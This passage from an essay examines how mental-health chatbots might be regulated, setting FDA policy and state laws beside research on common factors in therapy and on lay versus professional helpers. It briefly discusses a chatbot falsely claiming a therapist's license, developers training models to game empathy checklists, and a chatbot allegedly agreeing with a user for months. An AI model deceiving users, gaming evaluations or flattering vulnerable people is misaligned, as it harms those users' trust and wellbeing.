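The FDA has not yet turned this advice into rules. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that formal policy could be years away.

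The main idea in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) is a "competency-based approach" modeled on medical credentialing, with its training, licensure, supervised practice and periodic reevaluation. A device would first take standardized tests of its clinical knowledge and safety behavior. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance with actors playing patients, or by running the system in the background on real cases. The amount of evidence required would rise with the system's autonomy and with the damage a wrong answer could do. A psychologist's license similarly requires examinations and supervised hours. But examinations test competence, and a device that passed could still fail to relieve anyone's depression. The agency's approach would lose much of what distinguishes it if competence tests replaced trials that measure outcomes.

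MedTech Dive reports that a pilot program called TEMPO lets some companies, including the mental health companies Limbic and SonderMind, offer products to patients before the FDA has authorized them, while the companies gather data. Limbic's product, Unpacked, is a voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, in 20-minute phone calls to people on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews the sessions, receives safety alerts and can take over. Limbic submitted nine peer-reviewed studies with its application, so the idea had been tested before the pilot. But the pilot still collects part of the evidence after release, and it relies on clinicians to catch failures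 that a trial might have exposed.

Britain has gone a little further. Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI product certified there as a Class IIa medical device, a low-to-medium risk category. In Britain too, the maker's stated purpose determines whether device law applies. Private organizations designated by the regulator assess products in this class.

### Fixed protocols and changing models

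Software seems well suited to this kind of standard. Human therapists tend to drift from the manual once a trial's supervision ends, and the therapist Dana sees was almost certainly not in the trial. A company can give every patient the same version of the program that was tested in the trial. It can also keep complete transcripts, check every session for adherence, and rerun its tests whenever it likes.

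These advantages are clearest for older programs that show prewritten text. A language model writes each reply anew, so even a fixed version may answer the same message differently on different days, and a trial can test only some of the replies it might give. Developers can narrow the range of replies. According to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), Unpacked checks each message from the patient, builds a restricted set of instructions for the language model, and checks the draft reply before the patient hears it. This can keep a session on protocol, but a reply can pass the checks and still be clumsy or badly timed.

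Updates to the underlying model are a harder problem. Suppose a company tests its depression chatbot for a year, and then the supplier retires the model it runs on. The company switches to the successor, so the version it tested is no longer available. Covington reports that the FDA wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model, and is asking how they could detect and respond to their suppliers' updates. Contracts and technical controls are two options. Freezing the old version would keep the trial results applicable, but it would also leave in place any dangerous fault discovered later.

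The FDA's main answer is the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes in advance which changes it expects to make and within what limits, how it will track performance, and how it will inform users. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth trade group, urged the agency to use such plans and to hold manufacturers accountable.

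How much such a plan can guarantee depends on why the original product worked. Suppose the new model passes the same 500 test conversations as the old one by explaining the cycle of low mood, scheduling activities and responding correctly to suicidal statements. If the technique produced the benefit in the trial, this is good evidence that patients will still improve. But if patients improved because they felt understood, the tests may not have measured that, and a model that made them feel less understood could still pass. A maker therefore needs some theory of why its product works before it can say which updates are harmless. For a large change, it is probably safest to run a new trial, even a small one.

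Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests miss. Lenz notes that performance may drift without any distinct change to trigger a retest, and lists periodic testing and clinicians' review of sampled conversations among the FDA's suggestions. The agency is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward, though Lenz says it has been reluctant to do this in practice. The best argument for this approach is that monitoring a million users will reveal harms too rare to show up in a trial of 400 people. The drawback is that some users must be harmed before anyone detects the problem.

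### Products that claim no medical purpose

None of this applies to most of the products people use. US law does not count software as a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA Continues to Ease Regulatory Hurdles for Wearable Health Products* quotes FDA guidance, updated in January 2026, in which the agency says it "does not intend to examine" low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to "promote relaxation or manage stress" among the guidance's examples of wellness claims. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products that do count as devices.

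| What the product is for | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Managing everyday stress, at low risk | Wellness product, not examined |
| Offering a "skill of the day" to people diagnosed with a psychiatric condition | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not enforce the requirements |
| Treating major depression | Device, normally needs authorization |

Whether a company needs a trial depends largely on what it claims, even if the conversation it offers is much the same. This gives it a reason to avoid precise medical claims, including ones it might be able to prove. There are tens of thousands of mental health apps, and the FDA acknowledges in its executive summary that it has not reviewed most of them.

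The FDA could look beyond a maker's words when judging a product's intended use, because its rules also let it consider the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. An app that asks Dana the PHQ-9 questions, tells her she is depressed and schedules a course of behavioral activation looks like a treatment, even if its terms of service call it a wellness coach. The agency could act against such a product under existing law, but the 2026 discussion paper did not clarify what separates a treatment from a wellness product.

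A general assistant is harder to bring under the rules. Dana might ask it to fix a spreadsheet at noon and tell it at midnight that she feels like a burden. The assistant has no stated condition to treat, no defined group of patients and no course of treatment, so researchers cannot run a trial of its "intended use" as the FDA understands the term. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair opened the November meeting by saying it would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools.

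## The case for requiring good relational behavior

A general assistant has no intended use that researchers could test in a trial, but anyone can read what it wrote to Dana at midnight. A standard for relational behavior would use that text to check whether the helper found out what she meant, responded with some warmth, and noticed when it had misunderstood her. The same criteria apply to a psychologist, a retired teacher and an app marketed as a wellness coach, and changing a job title or a marketing claim would not exempt any of them.

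The idea behind such a standard is about ninety years old, but most of its best-known defenders thought a good relationship also needed some method.

### Rosenzweig and the dodo

Saul Rosenzweig, a psychologist at a Massachusetts state hospital, was puzzled that psychoanalysts, Christian Scientists and many others could all point to people they had cured. *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy* (Rosenzweig, 1936) opens with the dodo's verdict on a race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, that everybody has won and all must have prizes. Each school took its cures as proof of its theory. But the theories contradicted one another, so Rosenzweig suggested that the cures might come from something the methods shared and their practitioners had overlooked.

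He suggested several possibilities. Patients in any therapy can unburden themselves. Some therapists have a personality that helps people, and they are not confined to one school. A consistent explanation gives a troubled person a way to order their thoughts, even if it is partly wrong. And since the parts of a personality depend on one another, an improvement in one part may spread to the rest. It might then matter little whether Ruth started with Dana's days in bed or her belief that she is a burden.

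Researchers now use "dodo bird verdict" for the claim that all therapies work about equally well. Rosenzweig only assumed this for the sake of argument, and he called the assumption "not well-founded" because some treatments very likely suit certain cases better. In a footnote, he added that it would be more pressing to explain why all methods so often fail equally. He concluded that a good therapist needs an effective personality and a system of concepts, mastered and consistently applied, that bears on the patient's problems, though which system matters much less.

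Even equal results would not prove that therapies share their active ingredients, as the encyclopedia entry *Common factors theory* points out. Two drugs can lower blood pressure by the same amount through different mechanisms, and two therapies might likewise relieve depression equally well for different reasons.

### Rogers and Frank

By 1940 rival schools of psychotherapy had begun to agree on what they had in common. Grencavage and Norcross (1990) describe a meeting, reported in 1940, at which Rosenzweig, Carl Rogers and others settled on a list that included support, insight, behavior change and a good relationship.

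Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centered therapy, later went much further. In "The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change" (1957), he proposed that a client will improve if six conditions hold for long enough:

1. Two people are in psychological contact.
2. The client is vulnerable or anxious, because their experience conflicts with their picture of themselves.
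3. The therapist is genuine in the relationship and is not playing a part.
4. The therapist accepts the client without conditions.
5. The therapist understands the client's point of view from the inside, and tries to convey this.
6. The client perceives the acceptance and understanding, at least to a small degree.

Rogers offered this as a hypothesis for researchers to test, and held that nothing else was necessary, not even a diagnosis, a particular technique or special professional knowledge. If he was right, a standard that checked credentials or techniques would check the wrong things. But a standard for observable behavior would also miss part of what he thought essential, because nobody can judge genuineness from a transcript.

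In *Persuasion and Healing* (1961), the psychiatrist Jerome Frank compared psychotherapy with religious healing and other traditions. He argued that people seek help when they are demoralized, having lost confidence that they can cope, and that healers everywhere restore their morale by similar means: a trusting relationship, a setting that people associate with healing, an explanation of the trouble, and a ritual or procedure in which healer and sufferer both take part. Frank thought the explanation and procedure had to be convincing, but not necessarily scientifically correct.

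Frank did see a limited need for specialists. In a 1971 article that *Common factors theory* quotes, he recommended emotional support for people in a crisis caused by circumstances and spiritual guidance for existential anxiety. He wrote that therapists trained in specific methods are needed only to correct faulty habits of perception and behavior. California's legislators drew a rather similar line in SB 903 when they exempted peers and clergy but not anyone who treats a disorder.

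### Wampold's contextual model

The psychologist Bruce Wampold's *contextual model* is the most developed modern form of these ideas. Wampold sees therapy as a social healing practice. *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*, a study protocol, contrasts his model with the "medical model," in which therapy is a technical intervention that works through its particular procedures.

Therapy begins with an initial bond between client and therapist. *Common Factors (Wampold)* (2018), a blog post of extracts from a 2015 article by Wampold, quotes him as saying that people judge a stranger within about a tenth of a second. Once the client trusts the therapist enough to continue, therapy can help in three ways: through the real relationship, expectations and health-promoting actions.

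In a real relationship, both people are genuine and see each other realistically. According to *How Psychedelic-Assisted Treatment Works in the Bayesian Brain*, three features of therapy support this: what the client says stays confidential, difficult disclosures do not disrupt the relationship, and the therapist responds with empathy and care. Dana can tell Ruth she feels like a burden without Ruth withdrawing or telling her sister. For Dana, the other two pathways are Ruth's explanation of low mood, which gives her some hope, and the coffee on Thursday.

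Techniques contribute through the last two pathways. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes Wampold and Zac Imel, who say an effective treatment needs a "cogent rationale" that the client accepts and "therapeutic actions that lead to some health-promoting change". They add that the therapist has to believe in the treatment, and the client has to believe that the therapist understands them and has the expertise to help. A helper who gave Dana only sympathy would provide neither the rationale nor the actions.

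Wampold thinks helpers need techniques, but that the techniques are largely interchangeable, provided they are credible and lead the person to do something healthy. He disagrees with those who think exposure works because it corrects the particular fear that keeps a phobia going. Rogers would support a standard that tested only for empathy, but Wampold's view implies that it should also check whether the helper explained the problem believably and got the person to do something about it.

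Credentials have a small role in this account too. If clients improve partly because they think their therapist is an expert, displaying a license may help even where the training behind it adds nothing. A chatbot that falsely claims a license might then benefit some users by deceiving them. This hardly justifies allowing the lie, but it suggests that honest disclosure could slightly reduce the average benefit to users.

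### How programs rate lay helpers

A standard of this kind already exists for lay helpers. Brandon Kohrt and colleagues developed the ENACT scale (Enhancing Assessment of Common Therapeutic Factors) in Nepal. Their companion paper, *Development of a scoring system for non-specialist ratings of clinical competence*, explains that poorer countries had few tools for rating nonspecialists on common factors. An earlier team in Uganda had counted behaviors such as open-ended questions and paraphrases.

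ENACT is now the foundational tool on EQUIP, a free online platform that the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF launched in 2022. WHO's *EQUIP* page describes the platform as a source of assessment tools and courses for governments, training institutions and aid organizations. The current ENACT has 15 items, including empathy, rapport, goal setting, involving the family and assessing the risk of harm. A rater watches the helper talk with an actor playing a client and ticks the behaviors that occur.

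*Piloting competency assessments for an evidence-based brief psychological intervention* (Hemmo, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) gives sample behaviors from the item on exploring and normalizing feelings. The table uses invented responses to show how Ruth might score on this item after Dana says she is a burden to everyone.

| Level | Scoring rule | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any harmful behavior | Forces Dana to describe the emotion after she has gone quiet |
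| 2 | No harmful behavior, but one or more basic skills missing | Moves straight on to a question about sleep |
| 3 | No harmful behavior and all the basic skills | Encourages Dana to say more if she wishes, and tells her that many depressed people feel this way |
| 4 | The same, plus at least one advanced skill | Also asks Dana what it was like to talk about the feeling |

Under these rules, skill cannot make up for harm. If Ruth pressed Dana to describe the emotion, she would score 1 even if she then did everything in the bottom row. *Perspectives on competency-based feedback for training non-specialists to deliver psychological interventions* explains that all EQUIP tools use the same four levels.

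Hemmo and colleagues tested 13 helpers who worked with Syrian refugees in Switzerland. The helpers had no formal mental health training but had spent about 18 months delivering Problem Management Plus, a five-session WHO program for people distressed by adversity. Each helper had 15 minutes to learn about the distress of a new client, played by an actor. The actor would say something like "There are moments when I think about killing myself", and would raise the subject up to three times if the helper did not follow up. The full assessment, including feedback, took 65 minutes. The only rater had also trained and supervised the helpers, so the scores were not independent.

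After the ENACT role-play, the helpers did several more role-plays on Problem Management Plus techniques, such as managing stress and getting active again, and the rater scored these with a separate tool. EQUIP's designers thus treat relational skill as a foundation and also test the techniques, much as Wampold's model would suggest.

### Who may start seeing clients

EQUIP has no legal force. Each program decides what score a helper needs, and programs have set the bar in different places.

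*The effectiveness of Technology-assisted Cascade Training and Supervision of community health workers*, a Pakistani trial protocol, used an older version of ENACT that scored 18 items from 1 to 3. It required at least 2 on every item and treated 43 points out of 54 as satisfactory. The minimum on every item matters because, with only a total score, a helper could offset a dangerous answer about suicide by being very warm. A related trial, *Using technology to scale-up training and supervision of community health workers*, dropped the items on confidentiality and risk management as too clinical, so a health worker could pass without being assessed on how they would respond to a suicidal client.

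*Technology-assisted platform (TAP) for training and supervision of task-shared psychosocial interventions* (Atif, Nazir and colleagues, 2026) shows what a program may accept in practice. The researchers followed 50 women in rural Pakistan who had experienced depression around childbirth and were learning to treat it in others. None had worked in mental health care before. The training took about 18 hours, much of it led by on-screen avatars, and assessors tested the women the next day. Every woman scored at least Level 2 on every item, so none had shown harmful behavior, and the researchers judged them able to deliver the treatment under supervision. At most 15% had reached Level 3 on the ENACT items. A year later, at least 70% were at Level 3 or 4.

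The women therefore began treating people before most of them had all the basic skills. The program required only that they do no visible harm and have a supervisor, and it relied on practice to teach them the rest. This arrangement is attractive for a safety standard because it separates the minimum everyone must meet from the skills helpers can develop over time. But it depends on the supervisor, and a chatbot talking to Dana at midnight usually has none.

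How well the ratings predict results for clients is less certain. Hemmo and colleagues cite research linking professionals' competencies to better treatment, and say the same is probably true of lay helpers. Helpers may also behave better in a 15-minute session with an actor than they do with clients.

### Could a language model take the test?

Nobody appears to have published a study that rates a language model with ENACT or another EQUIP tool, but much of the procedure would carry over. Testers could use an actor's script in a chat window and run it thousands of times to estimate how often a model does something harmful. One role-play per helper can only show whether it happened on that occasion.

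Other parts would need rewriting, because a text chatbot has no posture or tone of voice to score, and "involving the family" means something different for a helper that cannot meet them. Researchers have mostly written new scales for AI instead. *PsychePass* (2026), for example, scores models on twelve qualities, including empathy, crisis handling, whether the model remembers details of the session and whether it keeps repeating the same words.

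### What the companion laws require

Several US states regulate how chatbots behave without requiring a licensed professional or a clinical trial. Of existing laws, these come closest to a relational standard.

| Law | Products covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Chatbots that a reasonable person would think can provide therapy | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, label advertisements, and do not sell users' messages or health information |
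| New York's companion law (in force since November 2025) | AI companions | Tell users at the start, and every three hours in long conversations, that they are not talking to a human; detect suicidal statements and refer the user to crisis services |
| California SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Companion chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is AI where users might be misled; publish and follow a protocol on suicide, with crisis referral; for known minors, give break reminders every three hours and take steps against sexual content |
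| California SB 1119 (signed September 2026) | Companion chatbots that interact with minors | Undergo independent child safety audits, among other protections |

SB 1119 also lets a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for the child, sue the company. The year's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general, according to the law firm WilmerHale's review, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

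Very few of these duties are relational in the therapeutic sense. A companion could tell Dana that it is AI, give her a crisis number when she mentions suicide, and misunderstand everything else she says without breaking any of these laws. Of ENACT's 15 items, the laws mainly touch the one on risk of harm, and even for that item they require a referral, whereas a trained helper would also explore what the person meant. New York's law mentions relational behavior in its definition of a companion, which includes asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. Such behavior helps bring a product under the law, but the law doesn't specify how to do it well.

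Some of the duties protect conditions that a good relationship needs. Disclosure helps users see what they are talking to, and Utah's limits on selling data give them a little of the confidentiality they would have with a therapist. But crisis referral can harm the relationship if a company handles it crudely. Suppose Dana finally admits that she has thought about dying. If the chatbot replies with a phone number and changes the subject, she may well conclude that she should not have said it.

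Utah comes nearest to a real standard of conduct, though meeting it is optional. A company gains a legal defense if it files and follows a written policy that meets a list of conditions. For example, the company must involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot and test that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist would. The law sets no method for measuring either risk. A role-play scale with harmful behaviors marked on it would be one way to start, if licensed therapists were also tested on it for comparison.

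### Appearing empathic and helping

The main worry about a relational standard is that a helper can seem empathic without doing any good. Dana might talk to a chatbot every night, feel understood every time, and still spend the next day in bed. Scholich and colleagues (2025) concluded that chatbots offer validation and reassurance, but give too much directive advice and ask too few questions first. A checklist that rewarded warm phrases would give these chatbots credit for what they already do well. Developers could also train a model on the checklist until it used such phrases whether or not they suited the person. Clients whose therapists show more empathy do tend to improve more, but the empathy may not be the cause.

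Rogers would see a deeper problem, because he required the therapist to be genuine. Few people would say that a language model that writes "I'm so sorry you're going through this" is sorry. Supporters of a behavioral standard can answer that nobody checks whether human helpers are genuine either. A tired volunteer who feels nothing at the end of a long shift may still ask Dana the right question, and would rightly get credit for it on ENACT.

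Their main reply is that a proper scale counts harm as well as warmth. Under ENACT's rules, a single harmful behavior puts an item at Level 1, however kind the helper was otherwise. Scales for AI can also count empty sympathy as a fault. *MindEval* (2025) lists validation "without any therapeutic direction" as a serious clinical problem. A system that soothed Dana every night and left her in bed would score badly on that scale.

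This is a good answer for any harm that is on the list and shows up during the test. The harmful behaviors on ENACT's list are mistakes that human beginners make, such as pressing a client for feelings, passing judgment, or dismissing a hint of suicide. A volunteer who meets a client once a week has little opportunity to agree with them for hours every night. The Raine family's lawsuit alleges months of such agreement, and a rater who watched any 15 minutes of it might have seen little besides patience and sympathy.

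## Early comparisons of professionals with lay helpers

If training and a license make a helper more effective, the clients of professionals should end up better off than the clients of lay helpers. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had tested this in dozens of studies. They disagreed about the results for the next 25 years, often about the same studies.

### The professors at Vanderbilt

Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley, psychologists at Vanderbilt University, published the best known of these comparisons in 1979. They wanted to separate the effect of a therapist's technical skill from the benefit of talking with any warm, understanding person. Five highly experienced therapists treated about 15 college students, most of them anxious, depressed and shy. A similar group saw seven professors who had no training in therapy but were chosen for their ability to form understanding relationships.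 Students in both groups could have up to 25 sessions, and other students served as controls.

Strupp and Hadley expected the therapists to do better than the professors. On average, students who saw the professors improved as much as those who saw the therapists, and both groups did slightly better than the controls.

The study was too small to show that training adds nothing, though writers have often cited it as proof. With 15 clients per group, a trial will miss a true difference of d = 0.5 about three times in four. With only five therapists and seven professors, one unusually good or bad helper could also move a group's average. Strupp later argued that the averages hid large differences between clients. The therapists did well with those who were motivated and took to them early, and had much more trouble with those who were hostile or mistrustful.

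Strupp and Hadley did control reasonably well for both age and status, according to Stein and Lambert (1984), who reviewed the field five years later. Most comparisons after Strupp and Hadley's lacked these controls, which matter because novices are usually younger than experts and have less standing, so a difference between the two may have little to do with training.

### One literature, several verdicts

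Also in 1979, the psychologist Joseph Durlak reviewed 42 studies that compared professionals with "paraprofessionals", helpers without conventional graduate training in therapy. Many of them were college students. *Shoulda. Coulda. Woulda*, by Rhodes, who studies youth mentoring, reports that paraprofessionals did significantly better in 12 studies and professionals in one. Neither group did significantly better in about two-thirds of the studies, so Rhodes overstates the result by describing it as a win for paraprofessionals "almost across the board". A small study can easily miss a real difference.

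Durlak thought that careful selection, training and supervision might well explain the results, and did not conclude that anybody could do the job. He cited an experiment in which college students tried to help struggling schoolchildren. Students without supervision achieved nothing, while closely supervised students did as well as professionals. He also suspected that paraprofessionals did best when the treatment gave them a clear sequence of activities to follow. If so, his review supports the case for techniques about as much as it weakens the case for credentials.

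Nietzel and Fisher replied in 1981 that the studies could not support Durlak's conclusion. According to Stein and Lambert, Nietzel and Fisher rejected nearly all of the studies. Many were ambiguous or had design faults so serious that nobody could tell what had caused the clients' improvement.

Hattie, Sharpley and Rogers (1984) pooled 154 comparisons from 39 studies, largely the ones Durlak had used. They reported that the average client of a paraprofessional ended up better off than 63% of the professionals' clients. That is an effect size of about 0.33 in favor of the paraprofessionals, which is surprisingly large given that many therapies beat a placebo by not much more.

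A year later, in *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?*, Berman and Norton (1985) objected to Hattie and colleagues' choice of studies and their statistical methods. They dropped the unsuitable studies, reorganized the data so that the statistical tests were valid, and found the two kinds of helper about equally effective. Professionals may have had a slight edge in brief treatments and with older patients.

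In their 1984 review, Stein and Lambert asked more broadly whether clients do better with the more trained or experienced of two groups of therapists. The less-trained groups included graduate students as well as lay helpers. The experienced therapists had six to seven years of training and practice combined, and the others averaged 1.4 years. The 46 effect sizes averaged zero. About half were zero, 17 favored the experienced group, and the remaining few favored the novices.

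They warned against taking those zeros to mean that the two groups of helpers were equally effective. Almost none of the studies had an untreated control group, so a tie could mean that both groups helped their clients or that neither did. Stein and Lambert (1995) later updated the analysis in *Graduate Training in Psychotherapy* and found somewhat more support for training, with more experience associated with modestly better outcomes and fewer dropouts.

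Faust and Zlotnick (1995) were less persuaded. In *Another dodo bird verdict?*, they examined the main criticisms of the comparisons and concluded that the studies' flaws had not biased the results against professionals. They considered it a sound finding that formal training does not predict successful therapy. Their point about bias is fair, since the critics had mostly shown that the studies were poor, not that they were biased. But an unbiased study can still be too imprecise to detect a modest difference.

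The 2005 Cochrane review *Paraprofessionals for anxiety and depressive disorders* shows how imprecise this evidence was. Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence to strict standards, and this review included only randomized trials. Five qualified, and their comparisons of paraprofessionals with professionals covered 106 people. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.40. On a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5, that interval runs from an advantage of about one point for one group to about two points for the other. The reviewers said there were too few trials to draw any conclusion about how the two compare. They were more confident that paraprofessionals did better than no treatment, though that result came from three studies of women treated by volunteers.

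None of these reviews found a large average advantage for professionals treating adults. Even small, flawed studies would have repeatedly found an advantage of around d = 0.8, but they could all have missed one of d = 0.2.

### Children who are afraid and children who misbehave

The results for children depend on the problem being treated. In *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy With Children and Adolescents*, Weisz, Weiss and colleagues (1987) pooled 108 controlled studies of people aged 4 to 18. They sorted the therapists into professionals with a master's or doctoral degree, graduate students, and paraprofessionals, who were mostly parents and teachers trained to deliver the particular treatment. Overall, the three groups did not differ reliably in effectiveness.

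They did differ with what the researchers called overcontrolled problems, such as phobias and shyness, where results improved with each level of training. Training made no difference with undercontrolled problems, such as aggression and impulsivity. The researchers suggested that the methods for these problems may be easy to learn and may resemble what parents already do when they enforce a rule.

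Weisz, Weiss and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of Psychotherapy With Children and Adolescents Revisited*, then repeated the analysis with 150 studies not included in the earlier one. This time paraprofessionals had the largest overall effect size, at 0.71, compared with 0.55 for professionals and 0.43 for students. The earlier pattern for overcontrolled problems, which now included depression, appeared again.

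| Who treated the child | Overcontrolled problems, 1987 | Overcontrolled problems, 1995 | Undercontrolled problems, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Graduate students | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Paraprofessionals | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

(The 1995 figures give more weight to larger studies, which tends to lower them, so the comparison to make is within each column.)

The advantage of 0.86 over 0.14 is weaker evidence for credentials than it looks, though at face value it would be the strongest in this literature. The two 1995 figures for paraprofessionals come from only nine studies in total, and the interaction between training and type of problem disappeared when the researchers gave every study equal weight. Most of the underlying studies compared treated children with untreated ones, not one kind of therapist with another. The therapists could therefore differ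 in the children they treated and the methods they used as well as in their training, as do a parent who runs a reward chart for a defiant six-year-old and a psychologist who treats a frightened teenager. Still, the same pattern appeared in two separate sets of studies, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it.

### Why the reviewers disagreed

Part of the trouble was that reviews defined "paraprofessional" differently. Durlak used it for people without graduate training in therapy. Weisz and colleagues used it for parents and teachers trained in the treatment. The Cochrane reviewers counted any mental health worker, paid or voluntary, who lacked a qualification in the psychological treatment being tested, which could include a psychiatric nurse with 20 years on the wards. If Ruth were the retired teacher with six weeks of training, she would be a paraprofessional under all three definitions,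 but she would share the label with people very unlike her.

Reviewers also disagreed about how much independent evidence they had. Hattie and colleagues used 154 comparisons, about four per study. If a reviewer enters each questionnaire result separately, a study that gave its clients ten questionnaires counts ten times as much as a study that gave them one. The combined result then looks far more certain than it is, and studies with many questionnaires can have too much influence on the average.

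A similar problem arises within a single study when several clients share a therapist. If Ruth is unusually good, all her clients tend to do well, and the researcher has learned less from ten of them than from ten people who each saw someone different. The *therapist effect* is the share of the variation in clients' outcomes that depends on which therapist they saw. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* cites one meta-analysis that put it at 8.6% on average, and two later studies that put it at 5% and 8%. Those shares sound negligible, but they matter once each therapist sees many clients:

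effective number of clients = actual number / (1 + (clients per therapist − 1) × therapist effect)

The studies in Stein and Lambert's 1984 review usually had about nine therapists in each group. If each therapist saw ten clients and the therapist effect was 8%, the 90 clients in a group would provide about as much information as 52 independent clients (90 / 1.72). A researcher who treats all 90 as independent will compute a confidence interval that is too narrow, and will sometimes conclude that one group is more effective when the groups differ only because one happened to include a gifted therapist.

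Researchers' own views may also have influenced the results. Stein and Lambert noticed that investigators who had argued for using lay helpers, or who had questioned the value of experience, tended to publish results in which the less-trained group did about as well as the more-trained one. They could not tell whether this came from bias, better treatments, or something else.

The most important complication was supervision. In the studies that Weisz and colleagues collected in 1987, professionals had nearly always selected, trained and supervised the students and paraprofessionals, and had designed the techniques they used. A parent or teacher's good results with a child might therefore reflect the supervising psychologist's skill. Stein and Lambert made the same point about adult therapy, and noted that researchers had good ethical reasons to supervise novices.

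So the usual comparison was between professionals who delivered a treatment in person and lay helpers who had learned it from professionals. It did not test help without professionals. Lay helpers could match the professionals even if professional knowledge were essential, as long as a manual and a weekly meeting can convey a modest amount of it.

### Whether experience helps

Researchers have also compared experienced therapists with inexperienced ones, reasoning that if training builds skill, practice should build more of it. The early reviews disagreed here as well. According to Stein and Lambert, Allen Bergin sorted 48 studies by their therapists' experience in 1971 and found positive results in 53% of those with experienced therapists but only 18% of those with inexperienced ones. Six years later, Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass analyzed 375 studies and found practically no correlation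 between years of experience and outcome. However, few of the therapists in those studies had practiced for long, so an effect of experience would have been hard to detect.

All of these reviews compared different therapists with one another. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) tracked the same therapists over time. It used records from a US university counseling center where 170 therapists had treated 6,591 patients. The average therapist had almost five years of data, and one had nearly 18. Patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire before every session, and the therapists could see the scores as they came in. The center assigned patients mostly by which therapist had a free slot, so senior staff did not systematically receive the hardest cases.

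On average, the therapists got very slightly worse, although some improved. The average decline remained after the researchers adjusted for features of the patients, the caseload and the therapists.

Experience seems to have helped therapists only in keeping people in treatment. As therapists saw more patients, fewer left after one or two sessions. The researchers measured improvement only in patients who came at least three times. Experienced therapists may have kept some difficult patients they would once have lost before the third session, and including these patients may have lowered their average results. That could explain part of the decline, but it would hardly hide a large gain in skill.

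The evidence for experience is slightly stronger in *internalizing disorders*, mainly anxiety and depression, which are roughly what the child researchers meant by overcontrolled problems. Walsh and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of clients with these disorders and found a small but statistically significant advantage for more experienced therapists. *The Effectiveness of Psychological Interventions Delivered in Routine Practice* also reports larger improvements in depression where qualified staff treated the patients than where only trainees did, but no such effect for anxiety.

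Experience may matter less when the treatment is tightly structured. In *Therapist Experience and Knowledge Acquisition in Internet-Delivered CBT for Social Anxiety Disorder*, patients took a therapist-guided online course of cognitive behavioral therapy. Those with experienced therapists improved by 0.98 standard deviations and those with inexperienced therapists by 1.06, which is no real difference. The inexperienced therapists logged in more often, about 33 times compared with 25, so extra effort may have compensated for their inexperience.

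Experience with the particular problem might matter more than years in the job. *Efficacy of Eye-Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing for Patients with Posttraumatic-Stress Disorder* pooled trials of a trauma treatment in which patients recall the event while moving their eyes from side to side. The effect size was 0.75 in trials where the therapist had already run therapy groups for trauma patients, and 0.23 in the others. The trials may have differed in other ways, but the result fits Chambless and Hollon's reply to the early skeptics.

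A license doesn't show whether its holder has treated many people with Dana's problem, or treated them well.

### Severe illness, dropouts and emergencies

According to Stein and Lambert, the adults in the early comparisons almost never had severe, long-lasting problems or needed a hospital, and 40% of the studies took place in college counseling centers. Even in this group, results tended to favor the more experienced therapists when the clients were more disturbed. *Effects of psychological treatments on functioning in people with Schizophrenia* offers a similar hint, with a benefit of 0.39 in 32 studies where only experts treated the patients and 0.16 in seven studies that also used trainees. The difference was not statistically significant, and trainees are not lay helpers, so this is only a reason for caution about severe illness.

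Average scores can also leave out people who quit treatment. In 1976 Sue, McKinney and Allen examined the records of more than 13,000 clients at 17 community mental health centers. Those who never came back after the first interview were more likely to have seen a paraprofessional. Stein and Lambert found the same tendency in several other studies, but not at college counseling centers, where the helper's training seemed to make no difference to whether students returned. Some people stop coming because they feel better. But if Dana had quit after one bad session with an untrained helper, a study that compared only those who completed treatment would have excluded her, and the helper's average might have improved.

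These studies were not designed to measure rare harm and were far too small to do so. The Cochrane comparison of professionals with paraprofessionals covered 106 people. If none of them had attempted suicide, the true rate could still have been nearly 3%. Pooling the older studies would not help much either, because the researchers recorded adjustment, anxiety and satisfaction, and seldom reported what happened when a client was in danger.

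Supervision matters even more for safety than for average benefit. A student volunteer whose client began to talk about dying could usually take the problem to the professional who ran the program, who had the training and the legal duty to act. The early studies therefore tested lay helpers with this protection in place. The lay helpers did roughly as well as professionals, which is a good reason to doubt that every helper needs a license, but it doesn't support removing the licensed professional who supervises them.

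## Trials of lay helpers delivering structured treatments

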